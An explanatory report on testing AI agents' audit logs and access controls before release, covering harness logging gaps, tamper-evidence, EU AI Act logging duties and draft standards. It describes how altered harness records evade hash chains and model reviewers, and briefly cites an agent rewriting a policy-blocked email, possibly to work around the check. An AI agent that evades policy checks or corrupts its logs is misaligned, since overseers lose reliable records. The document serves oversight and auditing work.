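# Testing the Audit Logs and Access Controls of Frontier AI Systems Before Release

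## What audit logs record in an AI system and what is tested before release

An audit log is a record of what a computer system did, which an organisation keeps so that others can check it later. Banks, hospitals and network operators have kept audit logs for decades. Developers of frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products that run on them, now keep audit logs too, largely because many of these products are agents. In an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, and other software carries them out. An agent can take hundreds of actions while nobody watches, and the log may be the only record of them.

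Developers make strong claims about these logs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a post about the company's agent service, describes an append-only log that holds every model call, tool call and result, and lets a user reconstruct a whole run. Testing a log before release means checking whether such claims are true.

### The path of one request

An office agent, invented here as an example, reads files, runs commands, makes web requests and sends email. A user asks it to summarise the three contracts in a folder and email the summary to the user's lawyer. The request goes to the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. The harness adds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant history, and sends everything as a list of messages to the model server, the computer on which the model runs. The model replies with either text for the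 user or a tool call, a request for the harness to do something. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the outcome to the list and sends the list back. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe this loop as typical of the open-source agents they surveyed. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

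In the example, the loop produces six tool calls: three file reads, a command that converts one contract to plain text, a web request that looks up a company's registered name, and the email. Each call is an event, meaning an action or change of state that the log should record. The web request and the email also go through a gateway, a component outside the harness that all actions of a certain class must pass through, such as a network proxy or a mail server. The entries go to a log store, and an auditor reads them on a search page or exports them to a file.

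| Point on the path | What a record there can hold | Who writes it | How an entry goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | The request, the user's account, any approval the user clicks | The product's front end | The front end stores only what it displays |
| Model server | Each list of messages that arrives and each reply | The model's provider | Tool output that the harness never sends back does not reach the server |
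| Harness | Messages, tool calls, results, refusals | The harness | The harness discards a reply, shortens its history, or crashes before writing |
| Place where tools run | Processes that start, files that change, exit codes | The operating system or a monitor beside it | The machine fails and its records go with it |
| Gateway | Destination, time and content of each email or web request | The mail server or proxy | The action takes a route around the gateway |
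| Log store | The entries that arrive, and when | The log database | A queue overflows, a retention rule deletes too early, a migration loses an hour |
| Auditor's interface | Who read or exported which entries | The access layer of the log store | A filter or row limit cuts the export short |

The harness writes most, and often all, of what an auditor will later read. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks to check whether any keeps a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the harness. The model cited a file and line for each verdict and found no framework that does. Thirteen keep nothing close to such a record, and the other three keep an append-only log that the running software itself writes. A second model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified. Human annotators checked a sample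 of the audit's other findings but not this one, so it rests on two models' readings of the code.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, is the clearest example of how such a record loses entries. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also leaves out of the record any reply in which a call has an invalid argument. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They noticed only because their test environment kept a second record outside the harness; the saved files looked complete. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 records were faulty, but a reader could not tell which ones from the saved files.

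Long tasks create another kind of gap because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and harnesses make room by replacing old messages with summaries or deleting old tool results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that the removed messages are recoverable only if they have been stored elsewhere. It also describes an early design in which the harness, the log and the agent's working environment shared one container, an isolated package of software. When the container failed, the session log was lost. Engineers watching the event stream could not tell a harness fault from a lost network packet or a failed container. Anthropic has since moved the log outside the harness, where it survives a crash. The harness still writes the entries, though, so the log will omit any event the harness does not report.

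The remaining points on the path can supply an independent record, which is an account of the same actions from a system that neither the harness nor the agent controls. Each such record covers only part of the path. Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it changed the output of a failing software test into a pass before either the model or the log received it. The record of traffic with the model then contained the same false line as the log. The operating system's exit code, a number that a process returns when it ends, exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, but an exit code does not include what the process printed. For the office agent, a mail server can confirm the email and its recipient but has no record of the three file reads.

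### What an entry contains

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, lists the usual components of an entry: a timestamp, an identifier of the source, a code for the type of event, the content, and optionally a mark of severity. The office agent's entry for its email might look like this:

```
{"time":    "2026-10-05T09:14:32Z",
 "source":  "harness/office-agent-1.0",
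 "event":   "email.send",
 "content": {"run": "r-0412", "call": 6,
             "to": "lawyer@example.org",
             "attachment_hash": "c07e...5a",
             "result": "accepted"}}
```

Under the draft, each entry should give the time of the event, and entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. The source field identifies what reported the event. Here, the harness reports that it handed over an email and that the mail server accepted it, which does not prove that the email was delivered. An auditor can use the run and call numbers to match this entry with the mail server's own, if the server also records those numbers. The hash is a short string computed from the attachment that changes if the file does.

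Most disputes will depend on the content field. An entry with only the event code would show that the agent sent an email but not to whom. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) finds this gap in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft's minimum fields for an agent's audit record include the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient.

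Engineers also keep operational logs to find out why a system is slow or broken. For that purpose, a sample of the traffic is often enough, failures need more detail than successes, and engineers can overwrite the file after a week. An audit log has to serve as evidence for someone who was not there and may not trust the operator, so it must also include ordinary successful actions and keep them for as long as anyone may ask about them. A severity filter that keeps an operational log small would remove the entry above, since a successful email is routine. SWE-agent drops refused replies, which may not matter to an engineer who wants to resume a task, but those refused calls could be the ones that interest an auditor asking what the model attempted. The ISO/IEC draft lists both debugging and auditing as purposes of logging, and one log can serve both if the audit's stricter requirements determine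 what is kept.

### Completeness, accuracy and tamper-evidence

A log is complete if every event in scope has an entry. It is accurate if each entry describes an event that happened, with correct details. It is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect changes made to an entry after the harness wrote it. Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Zhao borrows it from ISA 315, an international auditing standard that separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event).

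A log can have any one of these properties and lack the other two, as the office agent's six tool calls show.

- **Complete only.** A plain text file holds six entries, one for each call, but the entry for the email gives the wrong recipient. Anyone with access to the disk can edit the file without leaving a trace.
- **Accurate only.** The same kind of file holds five entries, all correct. The queue of the log store was full when the entry for the web request arrived.
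- **Tamper-evident only.** The developer has added a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so that a later edit to one entry breaks the chain. The harness skips the web request, writes the wrong recipient for the email and chains the five entries together. The chain verifies.

The last case deserves the most attention because developers often offer a hash chain as proof that a log is sound. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, another programming agent. They then made aider omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. It was working correctly, because a hash chain only detects changes made after the harness writes the record.

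Zhao gives an invented example with the same outcome, in which a signed and chained log contains three emails but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that the harness does not log, its entry may have been lost on the way to the log, or someone at the firm may have sent it by hand from the agent's account. Zhao also proves, for an explicit model of who writes what, that inspecting the log alone cannot establish whether it is complete. Suppose the agent sends two permitted emails in one history, and in another sends the same two plus a forbidden third, which it leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both, so no rule that reads only the log can give the right verdict in both cases. A test of completeness therefore needs an independent record or known actions performed by the tester.

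Writers on standards and security use the word "integrity" for different properties. SNIA's *integrity*, an entry in a data-storage industry association's dictionary, quotes the ISO/IEC 27000 definition, "property of accuracy and completeness". NIST's *data integrity*, from the US standards institute's glossary, gives the meaning common among security engineers, that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored. Another NIST entry, *assurance of integrity*, includes "complete and unaltered" among its definitions, and the ISO/IEC draft on logging uses "integrity checking" to cover accuracy, completeness and freedom from tampering. A developer who reports that a log passed its integrity tests may therefore have checked only a hash chain. A test report is clearer if it names the property tested instead of using the word "integrity".

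### Testing the log and evaluating the model

An evaluation of a model or agent measures how it behaves. For example, *HarnessAudit*, the framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), runs agents on tasks with simulated services and records their tool calls, resource access and messages through channels that the agents cannot manipulate. It then scores the runs against rules that were hidden from the agents. A log test instead checks whether the record is correct, whatever the model does. If the office agent emails a contract to a stranger and the log records this correctly, the agent fails its evaluation but the log passes its test. If the agent reads a harmless file and no entry appears, the log fails.

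A model that can judge an agent's work from its log may not notice when the log has been altered. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to read the records of programming runs and name the fault that the agent had been working on. They succeeded in 91, 81 and 74 per cent of runs. The researchers then altered one item in each of 115 records. The model that was best at naming faults flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the clean ones. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not pick them out even with the original alongside, so cruder ones might be easier to detect. Any errors in a developer's log still carry over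 into an evaluation that uses the log as evidence.

The model's behaviour affects a log test in one respect, by determining which parts of the harness run. SWE-agent omits log entries only when a model sends several calls together or a call with an invalid argument, so a tester whose model sends one valid call at a time would never find the omissions.

Several parties can do this testing. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation conducts on itself, from second-party audits by customers or others with an interest in it, and third-party audits by independent bodies, including government agencies. The developer has the easiest access because its engineers can read the harness's code and deliberately switch off components. An outside assessor can choose the actions and hold the independent record, so that the result does not depend on trusting the developer. A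 regulator can repeat the tests or examine the evidence from them, in some cases under a law that also requires the logs.

There is good reason to start testing before release, because nobody can recover an event that no component recorded. In another of Zhao's invented cases, an email needed prior approval from a person, but the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. No surviving record shows whether the approval existed. Zhao calls this case "undecidable", and an auditor who reported a violation would be wrong to do so. Before release, the developer can fix a missing entry and rerun the test, and can still route email through a gateway that keeps its own record. Tests at that stage cover only the events that somebody has thought to log, and the ISO/IEC draft warns that developers often cannot fully know what is important until a system is running. The developer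 will log more types of events after release, but the new entries will not cover events that happened before they were added.

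## What laws and standards require of AI logs

A tester can call an entry missing only if the developer has promised, or a law or standard requires, that the log contain it. For products sold in the European Union, the legal requirements come mainly from the AI Act of 2024, whose article on logging is less than a page long. Standards bodies are still writing the detailed requirements.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

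The AI Act's *Article 12* applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category made up of certain sensitive uses and certain regulated products. Such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Its logging must enable the recording of events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
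- monitoring by the provider after the sale;
- monitoring by the deployer during use.

The provider is the organisation that places the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it under its own authority. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements.

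Suppose a developer sells the office agent to employers for sorting job applications. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. A log entry showing that the agent emailed an applicant's medical certificate to a stranger would help identify a risk, and one showing that somebody gave the agent a new tool might point to a modification. To monitor the product after the sale, the developer needs to see how rejection rates differ between employers. Each employer needs to see whether the agent follows the instructions for use.

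Article 12 leaves the provider to work out which events these are. It prescribes log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A tester could use these four items as a checklist, but Article 12 has no such list for the office agent. It also has no requirement that entries be accurate or that later changes to them be detectable.

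Two other articles cover retention. Article 19, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Who must keep the office agent's log therefore depends on where the harness runs. If the developer runs it as an online service, the developer controls the log. If the employer installs it on its own servers, the employer probably has the only copy.

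None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act before its high-risk rules took effect. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendment came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties, including logging. They now apply from 2 December 2027 (a 16-month delay) to Annex III uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 (a 12-month delay) to AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, which other EU safety laws already regulate.

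### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

Most frontier models are general-purpose, and a general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system. The office agent, sold for summarising contracts and sending email, would probably fall outside Article 12 as well, though its status can change with its use. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), points out that a deployer can count as the provider in certain circumstances. An employer that uses a general office agent to sort job applications may count as the provider, and would then be responsible for the logging done by software that somebody else wrote.

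Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code.

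A code of practice, which the European Commission has endorsed and describes as voluntary, adds detail to these duties. Its signatories undertake to keep the model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and, if the model poses systemic risk, to give independent evaluators adequate access to the model. This documentation describes the model and how people evaluated it, but it is not a log of what an agent did. Access to the model does not give evaluators access to the log either, so an evaluator who sends questions to the model server cannot tell whether the harness recorded an email.

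### The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970

National standards bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. The public sample of that draft runs from the introduction to the start of clause 6.2, on traceability. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the other clauses. The final draft followed in 2026 and may differ from both the sample and the summary.

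The ISO/IEC text requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. The logging functions must then "generate logs accurately representing such events". The logs must therefore be accurate, but they need to be complete only for the events the provider has selected. A provider who can justify leaving out file reads could meet the requirement with a log that contains none.

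The provider must put the selection in writing, so clause 5.8, on technical documentation, is the most useful part of the public text for a tester. Where applicable, the provider must explain and justify the criteria for relevant events and for logging them, the accuracy and precision of timestamps, and any limits on memory, storage or processing power. The documentation must also specify the log's data structures and how the system handles failures, and the draft gives the example of a log memory that overloads. The draft does not prescribe a response, so a developer could document a harness that stops the agent, overwrites its oldest log entries, or drops new entries and carries on. The tester can fill the memory and check whether the harness behaves as the developer documented.

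The draft also requires the time in each entry to be as accurate and precise as the type of event and the system's purpose demand, and it recommends the format of ISO 8601-1, the international standard for dates and times. The office agent's timestamp, 2026-10-05T09:14:32Z, uses that format, where Z stands for universal time, and is precise to one second. If the agent reads three files within the same second, the timestamps do not show the order of the reads, and an auditor has to rely on the call numbers. The draft sets no numerical limit that would rule out one-second precision.

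Clause 7 sorts the triggers for logging into three groups. The first is the system's operation, with triggers that include software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, and a user's request and its outcome. The second is automated monitoring, which can trigger an entry when it detects an adversarial attack, unwanted bias, an input outside the system's domain, or model drift (a gradual change in the model's performance). The third is human oversight, such as an intervention by an operator. These headings suit a system that takes an input and returns an output, but the office agent makes six tool calls between its user's single request and the outcome. Clause 6 lists communication between the system and its components as a possible source of information, so a provider can include the calls in the log, but no heading in clause 7 names an action on an outside system.

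The required information is also mainly useful for diagnosing faults. According to VDE's summary of clause 8, logs must record error codes, messages, severity, impact and context, and how the error was handled: the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, notice to the user, escalation and recovery. They must also record timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. But the office agent's most damaging action might be an email sent to the wrong lawyer without triggering any error. To investigate that, an auditor needs a record of the recipient.

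The heading of Clause 6.4 is anomaly monitoring of the logging component, but the public sample contains nothing beyond the heading. Such monitoring would matter a good deal in practice because a logging component that has stopped cannot record that fact.

According to VDE's summary of clause 9, only logs required by law or regulation should be kept long term, in persistent storage with secure backups. A governance scheme sets the rules for who may read, write or delete entries. A third party gets access only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality, integrity, availability and eventual deletion. An outside assessor would therefore have to meet these conditions before getting access to the office agent's log, which may contain the text of clients' contracts.

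### The European draft, prEN 18229-1

CEN sent its own logging draft, prEN 18229-1, to its member bodies for comment in May 2026. The public sample covers the definitions and the first of the principles, and ends in the first row of a table of traceability levels. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for much of the engineering and adds what the AI Act requires.

The most valuable passage for a tester is a note that defines traceability, in the context of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if a competent authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The office agent's email entry is not enough to verify the version because it names the harness, office-agent-1.0, but not the model.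 If the developer switched models, the entries before and after the switch would look the same. In discussing the claim that a deployed agent is the one its developer documented, Zhao goes further and asks for identifiers of the model, of the tool descriptions that belong with that version, and of each control, such as an approval step.

CEN defines an event broadly, as any change of state or an expected change that does not occur. If the office agent waits for an approval that never arrives, that is an event, even though nothing happened that would prompt a harness to log it. The draft's examples, which include sensor readings, switches and processor load, lean towards industrial equipment.

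The definition of harm further limits which events the Act requires providers to log. Harm means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can lead to one of those. An email that discloses an applicant's medical certificate clearly qualifies. If the agent deletes a spreadsheet of last year's stationery orders, a provider could reasonably leave the event out of the required log, even if the deletion angers the customer. A developer who promises customers a log entry for every action has promised more than the Act requires, so a test of that promise needs to cover more events.

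The draft requires the provider to decide how much traceability is appropriate from the hazardous situations it has identified. The first question in the table is whether the associated harm is irreversible. If it is, logs must be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it, and the provider has to estimate how long that will take. It can be much longer than the legal minimum of six months. For example, a rejected applicant might learn of the agent's mistake a year later, when the job is no longer available, and find no log because the employer kept it for only six months.

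Only the headings of the later clauses are public. They group the events to log by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, detecting potential substantial modifications, monitoring after the sale, and supporting the deployer. Another heading covers continual reassessment of the events to log. A provider that follows that clause will change its selection of events after release, and a test run before release will not cover any events added later.

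### What citation in the Official Journal would change

Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final on 7 October 2026. Zhao cites ISO's project record, which listed ISO/IEC 24970 at stage 50.20 of the final draft from 28 August. Zhao also found prEN 18229-1 listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, says the two standards divide the work under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the law through an annex that maps its clauses to the Act.

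Following a standard is voluntary, and a published standard gains legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union. A system that complies with a cited standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission explains that the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, write that a provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail, but must still comply with the law.

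Citation would change how much weight a log test's findings carry. Today a provider and an authority could argue indefinitely about whether five missing emails in a thousand breach Article 12. After citation, the provider would start with a presumption of conformity, which a tester could challenge in two ways. Evidence that log entries do not accurately represent events would show that the provider had not complied with the standard, so the presumption never arose. Alternatively, an authority could use the test to argue that the system falls short of the Act even though it follows the standard. The Commission notes that only harmonised standards give this presumption, so a model provider that follows the code of practice does not obtain it.

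Catalogue entries give planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. The Commission reviews whether a standard matches the Act before citing it. Even if CEN meets these dates, the Commission will have only about six months for that review before the logging duties begin for Annex III uses. Developers designing logs today have to work from drafts.

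### The IETF and NIST drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a draft that deals with agents directly. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, who include engineers from OpenAI, AWS and Okta, describe how an agent can prove its identity and obtain permissions with existing internet standards. An IETF working group has since adopted the text and continued it under a new name. The July version, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) for short, requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour and its permissions after the event. Every audit event must record at least:

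- the agent's authenticated identifier;
- the user or system that delegated the task, when there is one;
- the resource or tool;
- the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it;
- a timestamp and an identifier that links the entry to a request;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any withdrawal of permission or other remedy, and its cause.

The office agent's entry has a time, an action, and run and call numbers that could serve as a link. It also has the recipient, which the minimum fields omit. It lacks the user on whose behalf the agent acted and the decision that allowed the email. A separate proposal circulated at the IETF, for a signed record, would narrow this gap. The record would hold a fingerprint of the exact request that was authorised, and a paired record would hold a fingerprint of the request the software actually sent. If the recipient changed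 between the two, the fingerprints would differ. Neither record would exist for an email that bypassed authorisation.

The July draft also requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which neither Article 12 nor the public clauses of the two logging standards require as explicitly. Its section on auditing does not specify how to make records tamper-evident or who should check that they are. How long records are kept depends on each deployment's security policy. The requirements are worded as mandatory but bind only those who choose to implement the draft.

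Zhao quotes from two NIST drafts published in 2026. AI 300-1, from July, provides templates for public documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so the templates have no separate field for an approval step or a rule about which commands an agent may run. AI 200-2, from August, is a framework for evaluating AI systems and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. Zhao reports no test of logs in either draft.

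### Test methods and pass marks

Neither logging standard lists a clause on testing in its table of contents. The other texts give no more guidance on testing, but several contain a requirement that a tester could turn into a test.

| Text | Requirement closest to a test | What a tester still needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system can automatically record events relevant for three purposes | A list of those events, except for remote biometric identification |
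| ISO/IEC 24970, draft of 2025 | Logs accurately represent the selected events | A way to compare entries with what happened, and a tolerable error rate |
| CEN's prEN 18229-1, draft of 2026 | An authority or the provider can verify version and purpose from the logs | A period to reconstruct, and a rule for when the account is sufficient |
| IETF draft on agent identity, July 2026 | Seven minimum fields, in tamper-evident records | A mechanism, a way to attack it, and the deployment's own policy |
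| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2, as Zhao quotes them | None for logs | Fields for system controls, and a test of the log itself |

Bisconti and Galisai give a reasonable explanation for the missing pass marks, arguing that a standard for AI in general cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. For example, a logging policy that suits a retail chatbot would not satisfy a forensic audit in law enforcement. They propose that general standards provide families of methods, and that profiles for sectors such as medicine, transport or banking set the thresholds. They also want standards to specify the contents of logs in more detail. For systems that act through tools, their proposed log records each tool used, its parameters and output, and the model's version, with synchronised clocks and tamper detection.

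Their argument explains the lack of numbers better than the lack of methods. Only people who know hospitals can say how many lost entries a hospital can tolerate. But a tester can find lost entries in much the same way in a hospital as in a shop, by causing an event and looking for its entry. A general standard could describe that procedure and leave the threshold blank.

Providers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CEN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft that CEN's logging standard relies on for its treatment of risk, requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. A provider that decided its office agent may lose one log entry in a hundred would have to justify the figure, but no clause in the public texts would rule it out.

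## Writing a test specification for logs

Developers usually say of an agent's log that "every action is logged". No test can settle that claim as stated, because it leaves open which actions count, what an entry must contain and how anyone would notice a missing one. Laws and draft standards leave most of these choices to the provider, so the developer and the tester have to make them in a test specification. The specification sets out what the tester will check and which results count as a pass, and it is fixed before testing begins.

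### Auditable claims and their verdicts

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- a policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each;
- a decision rule, fixed before anyone reads the records.

The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which practitioners first ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition, and a reviewer can determine this without examining any logs.

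Zhao's worked example begins with a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of the claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026. Each email had to meet version 3 of the firm's policy, which requires a grant (a permission issued by an authorisation server) that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email left. The auditor needs the separate logs written by the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway.

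This claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it would still hold if a person approved a batch of documents at once. A customer who had read only the firm's statement would not know that, so a test report should print the developer's statement next to the claim the tester checked.

The decision rule leads to one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy.
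- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

In the example, the claim is that every email the agent sent in March met the approval policy. The agent emailed a document to a press address after the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window. The authorisation server's log was complete for the period and contained no grant for that email, so the claim is contradicted. For another email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the hash. That email met the policy, but supporting the claim would require a match for every other email sent in March. A configuration file that requires approval leaves the claim undecidable, because it does not show which emails the agent sent.

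Zhao applies the same method to six claims that operators often make.

| Claim | Evidence that settles it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers of the model, tool descriptions and controls in the run's record match the documented versions | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | The log and an independent record agree in both directions, including on details such as recipients | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
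| "A person approves every external transmission." | A grant that a user approved covers each transmission and was valid when it ran | What the approver understood |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and grants | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chain match keys and a checkpoint held by another party, and an independent record confirms completeness | Proof that nobody could tamper; events that no second record covers |
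| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | A named version, a comparison with a trivial baseline for each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

Zhao created the example's records for teaching and has not tried the method on a running agent. But the method reveals missing elements while the developer can still add a record or narrow the claim.

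### Listing action classes and events

Zhao's method extends an earlier framework for judging single actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives five requirements from what an auditor must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper turns these, plus a question about missing logs, into an Auditability Card for developers to fill in. Its sample card, for a firewall that checks tool calls, discloses that the firewall's records do not cover delegation between agents. A tester who receives such a card can plan from the start to test the disclosed gaps.

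The specification begins with a list of action classes. The tester should compile it from the agent's tools, accounts and network connections, because a list taken from the log will leave out any class the log doesn't record. The office agent has four classes: file reads, commands, web requests and emails.

The scope of a test often leaves out work that no user directly requests. Suppose the office agent also rereads the contracts folder every night to update its summaries. A test script that types requests into the chat window would never start this job, which might write to a different log or to none. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, cause a similar problem. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's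 agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake. The paper proposes that each participant write its own record and pass on a shared identifier.

The office agent's specification therefore includes scheduled jobs and any sub-agents that the harness starts, and requires each of their log entries to include the parent run's number. It excludes agents run by other companies, although the log must still record what the office agent sent them. It also excludes several events that Pirch and colleagues consider relevant, such as memory updates, the installation of new skills and access to stored credentials, so even a perfect test result would not support a claim about those events.

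Next, the tester decides what counts as one event. If the agent runs a command that prints a file, the operating system records both a new process and a file being opened. A web request that follows two redirects may leave three lines in the proxy's log. The office agent's specification counts each tool call once, in the class of the tool the model called. Without such a rule, the log and the independent record won't match even when neither has an error.

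The specification also needs a rule for refused calls. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent rewrites the email and sends it after a person approves. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it routinely or was working around the policy. Refused calls need their own set of tests because a refused email never reaches the mail server. The tester can find these calls in a record of the traffic between the harness and the model.

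### Choosing the required fields

Nian and colleagues measure missing entries and missing fields separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that have an entry, and record fidelity is the average share of required fields that those entries contain. Suppose each of 300 emails has an entry with four of the five required fields, missing only the recipient. Coverage is 100 per cent and fidelity is 80 per cent, but an auditor could not check any of the emails against a rule about who may receive contracts. Nian and colleagues state more generally that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, compliance with it is undecidable from the log, however many events the log holds.

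The tester can therefore work backwards from the rules an auditor will want to check. For the office agent's emails, the log needs copy and blind copy fields as well as a "to" field, since the agent can add people in any of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so the entry can show if a fault changed a recipient between the two. It also records the policy checks, the approver, the prompt the approver saw, and the effects of the action.

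The same design leaves out the model's reasoning. Reasoning traces vary between providers and versions and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. Testers can check what an agent did without these traces, though leaving them out makes it harder for auditors to learn why it acted.

For each remaining field, the developer can log the full content or only a hash of it. With a hash of an attachment, such as the contract, an auditor can confirm that a given file is the one the agent sent, and the text stays out of the log. But the auditor needs a copy of the file to check. If somebody has since edited the only copy, its hash won't match the logged one, and the auditor can't recover what the agent sent. Hashing works poorly for recipients' addresses because an auditor can't read an unfamiliar address from its hash. It also gives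 little privacy, since anyone with the firm's address book can hash every address in it and look for a match. The office agent's specification requires full addresses and hashed attachments.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends redacting sensitive inputs and suggests encrypting selected fields and limiting access by purpose. Nian and colleagues list similar options but say they have not established which preserve enough detail for an audit. Clause 5.8 of the ISO/IEC draft requires the provider to explain and justify privacy constraints, so the specification should give the reason for each hashed or redacted field.

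Processing time is a weaker reason to drop fields from the log. Nian and colleagues report that a firewall built by members of their group, which checks and records every tool call with its full arguments, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply.

### Naming an independent record for each class

Each independent record covers only some of the agent's actions, so the specification should name one for every class of consequential action, as Zhao recommends. For the office agent, these are the operating system's file-access record and the records kept by a process monitor, a network proxy and a mail server.

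The tester should check that whatever writes each log is independent of the agent. If the office agent can run commands with administrator rights, it could switch off the monitor that records its file reads. The agent should have a mail account that nobody else uses, so that a colleague cannot have sent an unexplained email from it. The tester also has to switch on file-access records before the run, because many machines do not keep them by default.

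The plan for the office agent has 6,000 seeded events, which are actions the tester causes on purpose, knowing what log entry each should produce. The independent records are still necessary because the model may skip a file read that the tester requests. Without the operating system's record, the tester would mistake the missing entry for a logging failure.

### Setting acceptance thresholds

An acceptance threshold is a result, set before testing, that a test must reach to pass. Nian and colleagues include thresholds in their definition of an auditable run but give no guidance on what the values should be. They expect the values to depend on a deployment's risks, rules and policies. The office agent's specification allows a miss rate of up to 0.1 per cent in each class, an invented figure that a real developer would have to justify.

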